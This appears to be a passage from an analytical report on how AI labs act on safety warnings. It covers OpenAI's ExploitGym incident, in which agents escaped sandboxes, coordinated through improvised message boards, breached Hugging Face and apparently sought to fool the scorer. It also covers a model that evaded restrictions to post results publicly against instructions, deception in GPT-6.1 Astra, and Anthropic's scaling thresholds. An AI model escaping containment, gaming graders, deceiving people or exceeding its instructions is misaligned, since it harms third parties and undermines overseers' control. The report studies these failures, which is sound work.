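The Decoder, a technology news site, gives a different account of the testers' warning. It reports that OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers approved it anyway because it did well on measures of engagement, such as how often users came back. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, which would mean the warning was too vague for managers to understand. But if The Decoder is right, managers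 overruled a clear warning from the right specialists, and understanding the testers better would not have helped much. The testers' notes from the time would probably show which account is right.

OpenAI promised changes that could help in either case. It would block a launch over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It would also give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. But these promises were mainly about launches, and OpenAI never intended to launch the model that did most of the damage in 2026.

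### Hugging Face: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few employees used. The models ran as agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, inside sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct much of what its staff knew.

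| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say whom the team told |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
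| 5–6 July | After an internal server failed, responders found that it had an administrator-level compromise | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI realised |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
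| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity | Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved, and told the public the next day |

Staff had come across the agents' messages at least twice by the end of June. Yet when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. One team knew that OpenAI's models were getting out, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says more broadly that OpenAI "knew in late May."

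In early July, the responders did most of what a security team should do after a break-in. They removed the model's access and closed the weaknesses it had used. But OpenAI was about to run the model again, and closing one route out did not stop it from looking for others. On 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents reached the internet by a different route and set up a new message board.

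An alignment researcher would probably have asked what the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for probing its surroundings when the proper tools didn't work. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply during one of its training runs. In July, the evidence was in training records, which the security responders had no obvious reason to read.

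The 27 June advice is harder to explain, because OpenAI has not given the on-call staff's reasons. ExploitGym tests hacking, so after responders traced the alert to it, the activity may have looked like part of the test. Kasper's engineers likewise mistook a new fault for a familiar one. But someone may also have understood the danger and been reluctant to interrupt an expensive run. Some staff have claimed that commercial pressure contributed to the incident.

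#### How much outsiders could check

Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, and gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. The three researchers spent six days on site over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. The incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their remit, so the researchers can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what in the weeks before the breach.

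METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR also said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

Even with this limited access, the outside researchers reached a different explanation from OpenAI's. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The researchers found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. Locking away the answers would be a good remedy if the agents were looking for solutions, but not if they were trying to fool the scorer.

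Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not released the instructions it gave the agents, so readers can't judge how clearly it had told the agents where to stop. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

### OpenAI's diagnosis and remedies

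OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in new ways that don't fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising such behaviour may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training. The early July response fits this diagnosis well, since a security team handled the event as a security problem and missed what it implied about the model. The diagnosis is also convenient for OpenAI, because it attributes the failure to categories rather than to anyone's priorities. OpenAI did concede that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

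The company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure will set severity levels and name the teams that must take part in a response. It will also list the behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specify who can decide to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. If the rule on restarts had been in force on 7 July, one identifiable person would have had to approve resuming the evaluations, and might have asked the other teams what they knew.

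The list of triggers has the same strength and weakness as a standardised form. A security responder who saw agents leaving each other messages would have to report it if the list included it, but in May 2026 it might not have occurred to anyone at OpenAI to list a message board.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends less on foresight, because staff pause the activity unless they can clear a serious alert within that time. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody made a convincing case for stopping it, whereas under the new rule somebody would have to justify continuing. Thiokol's engineers had the opposite burden of proof in 1986, when they were expected to show that launching Challenger was unsafe.

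Responders still need expertise to clear an alert. Suppose a lab gets 50 serious alerts a month and 1 is real. If responders can clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour, they will pause work about 6 times a month (49 × 0.1 + 1). If they can clear only half in that time, they will pause work about 25 times, and managers may soon want to relax the rule.

Responders may also dismiss a real alert. The June responders correctly traced theirs to a known evaluation, but the agents really were doing what the alert indicated. With half an hour to decide, responders could easily take the link to a known evaluation as proof of a false alarm. The rule also applies only to the most severe alerts, so it would have covered the June alert only if that alert had been rated severe enough.

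OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but the company expanded the monitoring after learning what this kind of misbehaviour looks like, and an unfamiliar kind would be a harder test. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so another would have helped only if it had made them stop.

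### Warnings that stopped work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a warning that the company did act on. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and was monitoring its behavior. Staff once told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. The model instead got past restrictions and posted them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as called for by the rules of the public contest it was working on. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already used the results.

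Earlier models had given up when a restriction stopped them, so tests designed around shorter tasks had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the outcome is not. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the weeks that followed.

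The Hugging Face breach led to larger stoppages. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs until new safety and security requirements were in place. It restarted a large run on 28 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

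In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Working unsupervised gives a model more chances to exceed its instructions, but it also makes the model more useful, so the decision probably had a real commercial cost.

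### What differed

The warnings that stopped work had a formal role in OpenAI's decisions. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and it had no set rule for weighing a tester's unease against good numbers. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block Astra and similar models even from internal use. Researchers who found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore point to a standard the model had failed to meet, and did not have to persuade managers that deception justified a delay.

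People's expectations also mattered, since the same transcript might have caused alarm in one setting and not in the other. Those who ran the trial of the long-running model wanted to learn how it behaved, so bad behaviour was a finding. ExploitGym was meant to measure ability, so staff could mistake bad behaviour for a side effect of a difficult hacking test.

Part of the difference also comes from how much OpenAI had to give up to act on a warning. Cutting off a few employees' access to an experimental model disrupts little. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice, but Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. Ignoring a warning had also become riskier. By the time OpenAI published its technical report, 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney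 general had subpoenaed it, The Next Web reported.

By September, OpenAI had new rules, better monitoring, more worried staff and stronger reasons to be careful, so it is unclear which of these led it to cancel the release. The pause of the long-running model is more informative because it came before the breach became public. OpenAI had restored access several weeks before 20 July, so the pause probably came before on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue in June. OpenAI was under much the same commercial pressure both times, but stopped in one case and carried on in the other. Differences in what staff were looking for, and in whether they had planned for a pause, explain this better than a general unwillingness to stop work, though the comparison would be more reliable if pausing had been equally expensive in both cases.

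OpenAI also chose which of its successes to describe. It has not published a list of staff warnings that managers set aside without visible harm, or of pauses that turned out to be unnecessary. No one will find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it.

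## Safety frameworks, risk reports and safety cases as shared documents

The researchers who found deception in GPT-6.1 Astra could cite a written standard. Such a standard helps only if the people who rely on it understand it the same way, and in an AI lab those people have different specialties. Policy staff write a risk threshold, evaluators turn it into tests, model builders plan around it, and executives decide whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is unusually easy to follow through these steps because outside evaluators saw the data behind it and the company had to describe it to investors.

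### What "twice as fast" means

Anthropic worries that AI systems that speed up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets a threshold for this capability that can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

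Policy staff added an example to explain "double". Suppose that in a normal year a lab uses 3 times as much computing power and makes its algorithms 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so the lab has doubled its rate when it makes an 81-fold gain in one year. An engineer who took "double" to mean an 18-fold gain would conclude far too early that the company had crossed the threshold.

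An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, had a worse ambiguity. It referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

The two meanings are far apart. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Faster research improves algorithms but doesn't by itself supply more computing power for training. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows 3 times a year, algorithms have to improve by

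81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3³

so they have to progress three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra's own range is about 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 after several months of fast progress have used up the easier discoveries.

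By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would make overall progress only (1 + √2) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.2 times as fast, so a research manager could truthfully report that AI had doubled everyone's output while the company was still well short of its threshold.

### From a definition to a measurement

Evaluators have struggled to test for any of this. In February, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out an earlier version of the threshold with confidence, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. Its risk report that month drew on a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. By August,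 according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because models scored too close to the maximum.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, give these figures from the assessment:

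| What the figure describes | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Staff's own work with the best internal model, by their estimates in informal polls | about 12 times |
| Growth of the index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Growth of the index, under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth of the index, with other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

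Staff at Anthropic could quote any of these figures as "the speed-up". The figure of 12 is roughly what Cotra's reasoning would predict for a company whose overall progress had doubled, so it doesn't contradict METR's figure of 2. But an engineer who had only seen the poll might think Anthropic had passed its threshold long ago.

METR's comparison also differs slightly from the policy's. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its progress with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. METR compared it with the period from March 2024, and acknowledged that slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later rise look larger.

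### Disagreements over facts and over words

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

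METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

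METR and Anthropic had the same estimate, so this part of their disagreement was about how to describe it. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. That chance would be lower if Anthropic was right to suspect that the estimate was too high. Either way, a reader of the public version could not have known that the company was so close to the threshold.

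A disagreement can be treated as factual if both sides would agree once they had all the data. How much of the speed-up came from AI is one example. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Better measurements could bring them closer together.

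People who agree on every number may still disagree about what a policy requires. Suppose everyone accepts that progress is 2 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times as fast as before, because of other changes such as hiring. One reader compares today's rate with the old one, gets 2, and concludes that the company has met the threshold. Another notes that the policy also requires a comparison with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that means today's company without AI, the answer is 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7, which is too low. The wording allows both readings, so more measurement wouldn't settle the disagreement.

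Somebody has to decide how to interpret a safety policy when its wording is unclear. At Anthropic, this is the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, which the board approves, and decides with the chief executive whether each risk report is adequate. Having one person deal with the wording, the evidence and the decision should reduce misunderstandings, but it also gives that person a great deal of influence over whether the company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, but an interpretation they disagree with may not count as a breach.

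### A threshold met by expectation

Zinner compares successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it already. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

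Counting expectations makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But the policy does not state how soon the doubling must come or how likely it must be. A loose reading of "expect" would cover a lab that thought in 2024 that AI would double its progress one day. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's reasoning either, because its forecasts for future models are among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up.

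The meaning of the threshold may also have shifted between documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research. But Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold, and the company has promised to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it's unclear whether that promise is any closer to applying.

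In its November decision, Anthropic relied on the part of the definition that is easier to meet, which is some evidence against the suspicion that it always chooses the interpretation that gives it the least to do. But a company about to sell shares may not mind telling investors that its research is speeding up.

Meeting the threshold does create work for the model builders. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. The invented engineer's change to the grader would presumably be in those logs, though the AI would still have to recognise the problem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company has committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic says the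 roadmap should encourage work that requires several parts of the company to collaborate and sometimes make sacrifices. It also says the goals are not hard commitments, so a team with a model to deliver may find them easier to postpone than a launch.

### OpenAI's advisory group and staged reviews

OpenAI relies more openly on judgement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses tests as proxies for its thresholds and treats the decision about whether a model has crossed one as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, makes recommendations. OpenAI then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning.

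Those conditions could be the most useful part of the record for model builders. An engineer who would never read a whole risk assessment might remember one line, such as "This assessment no longer holds if graders can see the model's reasoning."

OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out. If Anthropic had done the same in August, its private statement that it might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 would probably have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. A rule like this makes disputes over a figure such as 1.97 less important, but it causes more false alarms.

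The framework also lists ways for OpenAI to learn of a safety incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, and notices from regulators or the press. Staff then decide how serious the incident is and which teams to tell. A team saw the agents' message board that same month, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard of it by early July. Anyone relying on the framework in June would have seen a clear route from employees to the responders, and no sign that an important observation had not reached them. OpenAI has since revised its procedures.

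In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI also reported that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The second review should catch problems that the first missed, but only if the two differ. If each independently catches half of all serious problems, together they catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%. If the second group of reviewers reads the same safety case and accepts the same mistaken premise, the figure stays close to 50%. Both reviews also come after at least some of the training and testing, which can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

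### Safety cases as a trading zone

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that safety cases could do more than support decisions about particular models. They think a safety case could be the boundary object in a trading zone, in Galison's sense, between basic scientists who want to understand how AI systems work, applied scientists who test and repair them, and the policymakers and regulators who govern them. Applied scientists would build the safety case from test results. Basic scientists would take research questions from the steps in its argument that nobody can yet justify. Policymakers would use it as a standard to write into law.

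The model for this is nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires designers to show that a new reactor would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and publishes guidance on how to calculate this. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, that limit implies at most

100 × 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4

expected accidents. An official can judge whether 0.4 is acceptable without following the physics, and an engineer can work out which valve contributes most to it. Like the equivalent circuits of wartime radar, the number lets each group work in its own way.

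The proposal's supporters concede that AI has no comparable science behind it. They think nobody can yet make a sound safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system, and that writing one now would be like estimating a reactor's risk without nuclear physics. They also recognise that some basic research is so abstract that applied scientists can't see its relevance, so somebody would have to translate it. Collins and Evans give this job to people with interactional expertise, and the safety case would not remove the need for them.

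The proposal is a promising way to choose research questions, because a gap in a safety case is useful to a scientist even if the case fails. It is less suited to catching problems in this year's models, since a regulator who reads a polished argument built on immature science may not see how much of it is guesswork.

### Documents written for approval

People usually write safety cases to get permission to do something, which gives them a reason to play down their doubts. The Columbia slide put its doubt at the bottom, where readers could easily miss it. The doubt in Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" appeared in the private report that executives had to approve, but not in the public version. This example suggests that uncertainty can disappear when a company publishes a document, more than when its staff seek approval for one.

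Writing out an argument can also expose its weak points. Anthropic based the misalignment part of its August report on eight numbered claims, including the claim that its threat modelling was sufficient, and added a section on limitations. Critics can dispute a specific claim, much as METR did when it questioned one premise of the 2025 pilot report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that a gap in a safety classifier had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, came to value them because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

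Outside reviewers seem to help most when they can still change the document. METR (2026) reviewed a February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version in March. It expected the company to update the public report to match. Such a report is still partly what Lee calls a boundary negotiating artifact, because its readers are helping to decide what it should contain.

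Anthropic also relies on its own staff as readers. It promises to share each complete risk report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has regular clearance. An engineer who knows how the model was trained could then notice a false statement about its training. If each of 200 readers has a 1% chance of spotting the error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. But the August report is 186 pages long, which would take about six hours to read at two minutes a page. If only 20 of the 200 read the relevant part, the chance falls to 18%. The policy sets how many people must receive the report, but it doesn't show how many read it or whether they understand it as its writers intended.

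### Outside auditors

Auditors may soon be able to find out. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

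The usefulness of audits will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's policy already provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked. An auditor with the same brief could confirm that 200 employees received a risk report, which would be as uninformative as Ontario's figures for completed surgical checklists.

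Testing whether a document means the same thing to different groups would be more useful. An auditor could describe an invented company where progress is twice the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then ask ten evaluators, ten model builders and ten policy staff, each in private, whether the company has met the threshold. If most evaluators said yes and most model builders said no, the lab could settle the wording before a real decision depended on it.

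## Interviews, publication records and public statements by AI staff

Academics have long interviewed people who build AI products and tested tools meant to help them understand one another, so an auditor who privately interviewed evaluators and model builders would have a precedent. Other academics have counted who writes papers with whom. Few of the people in either group of studies train the most capable models. Evidence from inside the leading labs comes mainly from staff who speak publicly, often as they leave, and they talk more about pressure and authority than about how well safety specialists and model builders understand each other.

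### Shared tools for product teams

*AI LEGO* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier interview studies. Piorkowski and colleagues (2021) described how AI teams coordinated through a mix of documents, tickets and meetings, which often left important assumptions unstated. Nahar and colleagues (2022) also identified communication problems. Several studies, including one by Deng and colleagues (2023), found that people in different jobs interpreted fairness differently and that responsibility for it was unclear.

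Wu and colleagues then interviewed four developers, two product managers and two designers. All eight thought that someone technical should start the plan for a new AI system, but five described trouble when the plan reached non-technical colleagues. The researchers built a web tool, AI LEGO, to make this handover easier. It divides a plan into stages such as data, training and testing. At each stage, it shows the developer what to describe and gives the reviewer questions to ask. A fuller version also uses an AI model to play people the product might affect, such as a teenage film fan.

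To test the tool, Wu and colleagues put 18 other practitioners into six teams of strangers, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for three products based on real AI incidents. The product manager and the designer then looked separately for design choices that might cause harm. Each person used all three tools, one for each product.

| Tool | Average number of problems found per reviewer | Median likelihood of the problems, out of 4 |
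|---|---|---|
| Google Docs with a standard table of harms | 1.9 | 2 |
| AI LEGO with stages and questions only | 3.7 | 3 |
| AI LEGO with simulated people as well | 5.6 | 3.25 |

This is some of the most direct support for Star and Griesemer's idea that a good shared document can supply much of the understanding that groups need to work together. The developer and the reviewers did not discuss the plans, yet reviewers found about three times as many problems when they used the full AI LEGO tool as when they used Google Docs. Two of the researchers rated the problems without knowing which tool had produced them. They judged those found with AI LEGO more likely to occur but saw no significant difference in severity. The study included no sound plans, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have got the best score. One designer worried about not knowing which of the simulated people's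 complaints were true or important.

A good question on a form can also go to someone who can't answer it. At the training stage, reviewers using AI LEGO have to think of ways the training might go wrong. A product manager reading the invented engineer's plan would probably have no answer, while an alignment researcher would have one at once. Wu and colleagues identify participants' employers only by size, so it's unclear whether any participants worked on frontier models.

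Landa-Oregi and colleagues had a harder time making their tool for regulatory sandboxes understandable to everyone. They first described the idea to ten people at a technology conference, but only the technical people really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and to 60 at a workshop that included regulators, and learned that it still focused too much on technical testing. They added simple checklists and a step for describing what a system is for, then showed it to about 70 more people. Both technical and non-technical users liked this version.

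Their evidence consists of notes from demonstrations and discussions, and people can like a tool without understanding each other any better. The first round is more informative because it shows that experts designing for three groups can easily produce something that only one group understands. An alignment team drafting a form for grader changes could make the same mistake. Landa-Oregi and colleagues also give a good example of a number that everyone can read but interpret differently. A 99% accurate object detector may be acceptable for a security camera but not for a car that has to avoid pedestrians.

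### Who writes papers with whom

Publication records cover far more people than interviews do. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared AI safety, which they associate with deceptive behaviour and existential risk, to AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

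For comparison, their network included 1,233 authors who worked only on safety and 1,003 who worked only on ethics. If those authors had chosen each other without regard to field, the share of collaborations within a field would have been about

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

so 83.1% does suggest a strong preference for one's own field. But another 2,328 authors, about half of everyone in the network, had used the vocabulary of both fields in their papers.

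Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their detailed results, which are about authors, make this look less remarkable. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having a great many co-authors, whichever field they belong to. The better evidence for a real but modest gap is that 16.9% of safety researchers and ethics researchers were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

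Both fields examine what can go wrong with AI, so the study doesn't measure the distance between alignment staff and model builders. It also leaves out preprints and company reports, where labs publish much of their safety work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used an AI model to judge how 3,555 papers from the same two fields dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest score just for never mentioning the other field. Someone writing about how to detect reward hacking may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination, so the figure is weak evidence of either hostility or ignorance.

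They also point out that merging communities may be undesirable, because separate ones can pursue independent lines of inquiry. In Galison's curve-counting example, the physicists' answer exposed the mathematicians' error because the two groups had worked separately.

The people who cross between groups may matter more than the averages. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper on a sociology conference's programme for August 2026, maps collaborations in AI safety. It reports that researchers with hybrid credentials connect universities with companies. These researchers resemble Collins's referred experts, who learn a skill in one group and take it to another. The paper describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and treats uncertainty about what the field's task is as productive.

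Co-authorship is a weak measure of understanding, though. Two people can divide up a paper without reading each other's half closely. Collins also learned his physics largely through conversations that would not appear in an author list. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still spread between the fields.

Companies also decide what their staff can publish. A former OpenAI employee, quoted anonymously in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, recalled policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A gap in the publication record may therefore mean that researchers expected trouble getting approval, even if they understood the subject and talked about it every day.

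### Whether to translate alignment ideas early

*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers damage their ideas if they explain them too early in terms that machine-learning engineers already use. An ontology here means the basic concepts that people use to describe a subject. Most advice on bringing the two groups together assumes that alignment researchers should use the engineers' terms.

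In the older set of machine-learning concepts, engineers gave a system its goals through a reward function. Those concepts had no natural place for telling an AI what to do in ordinary language, or for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Alignment researchers used both ideas anyway. Once language models arrived, the ideas described them well, and machine-learning researchers adopted them without changing much else in their thinking.

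The essay's main example of a harmful translation is "goal misgeneralisation", a phrase for a model that learns the wrong goal from its training. The phrase suggests that there was one correct way to generalise from the training examples and the model missed it. The author thinks the deeper problem is that nobody has defined correct generalisation. An engineer who hears the translated version may look for a better training set and never ask what correct generalisation would be. The author regrets devoting a paper to this kind of translation and thinks funders pushed too hard for it.

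The author also concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at forcing alignment researchers to be more precise and to learn the existing literature. Even the essay's own examples of translation had mixed results. Putting one idea into machine-learning terms as "out-of-context reasoning" seems to have helped researchers design interesting experiments. A commenter recalled that OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studied how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, was meant to let machine-learning researchers contribute to alignment, and agreed that it had not worked out. But the commenter dismissed the essay's preferred research, on models' personas, as unfalsifiable stories.

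That last objection matters because protecting an idea from outsiders protects it even if it is wrong. The essay names alignment ideas that later proved useful, but the ones people quietly dropped are harder to remember. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers studying models' internal workings often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences. It also quotes a group of researchers who fear that a tight-knit community may read too much into signs of scheming by AI systems, as researchers once did with apes that seemed to use language.

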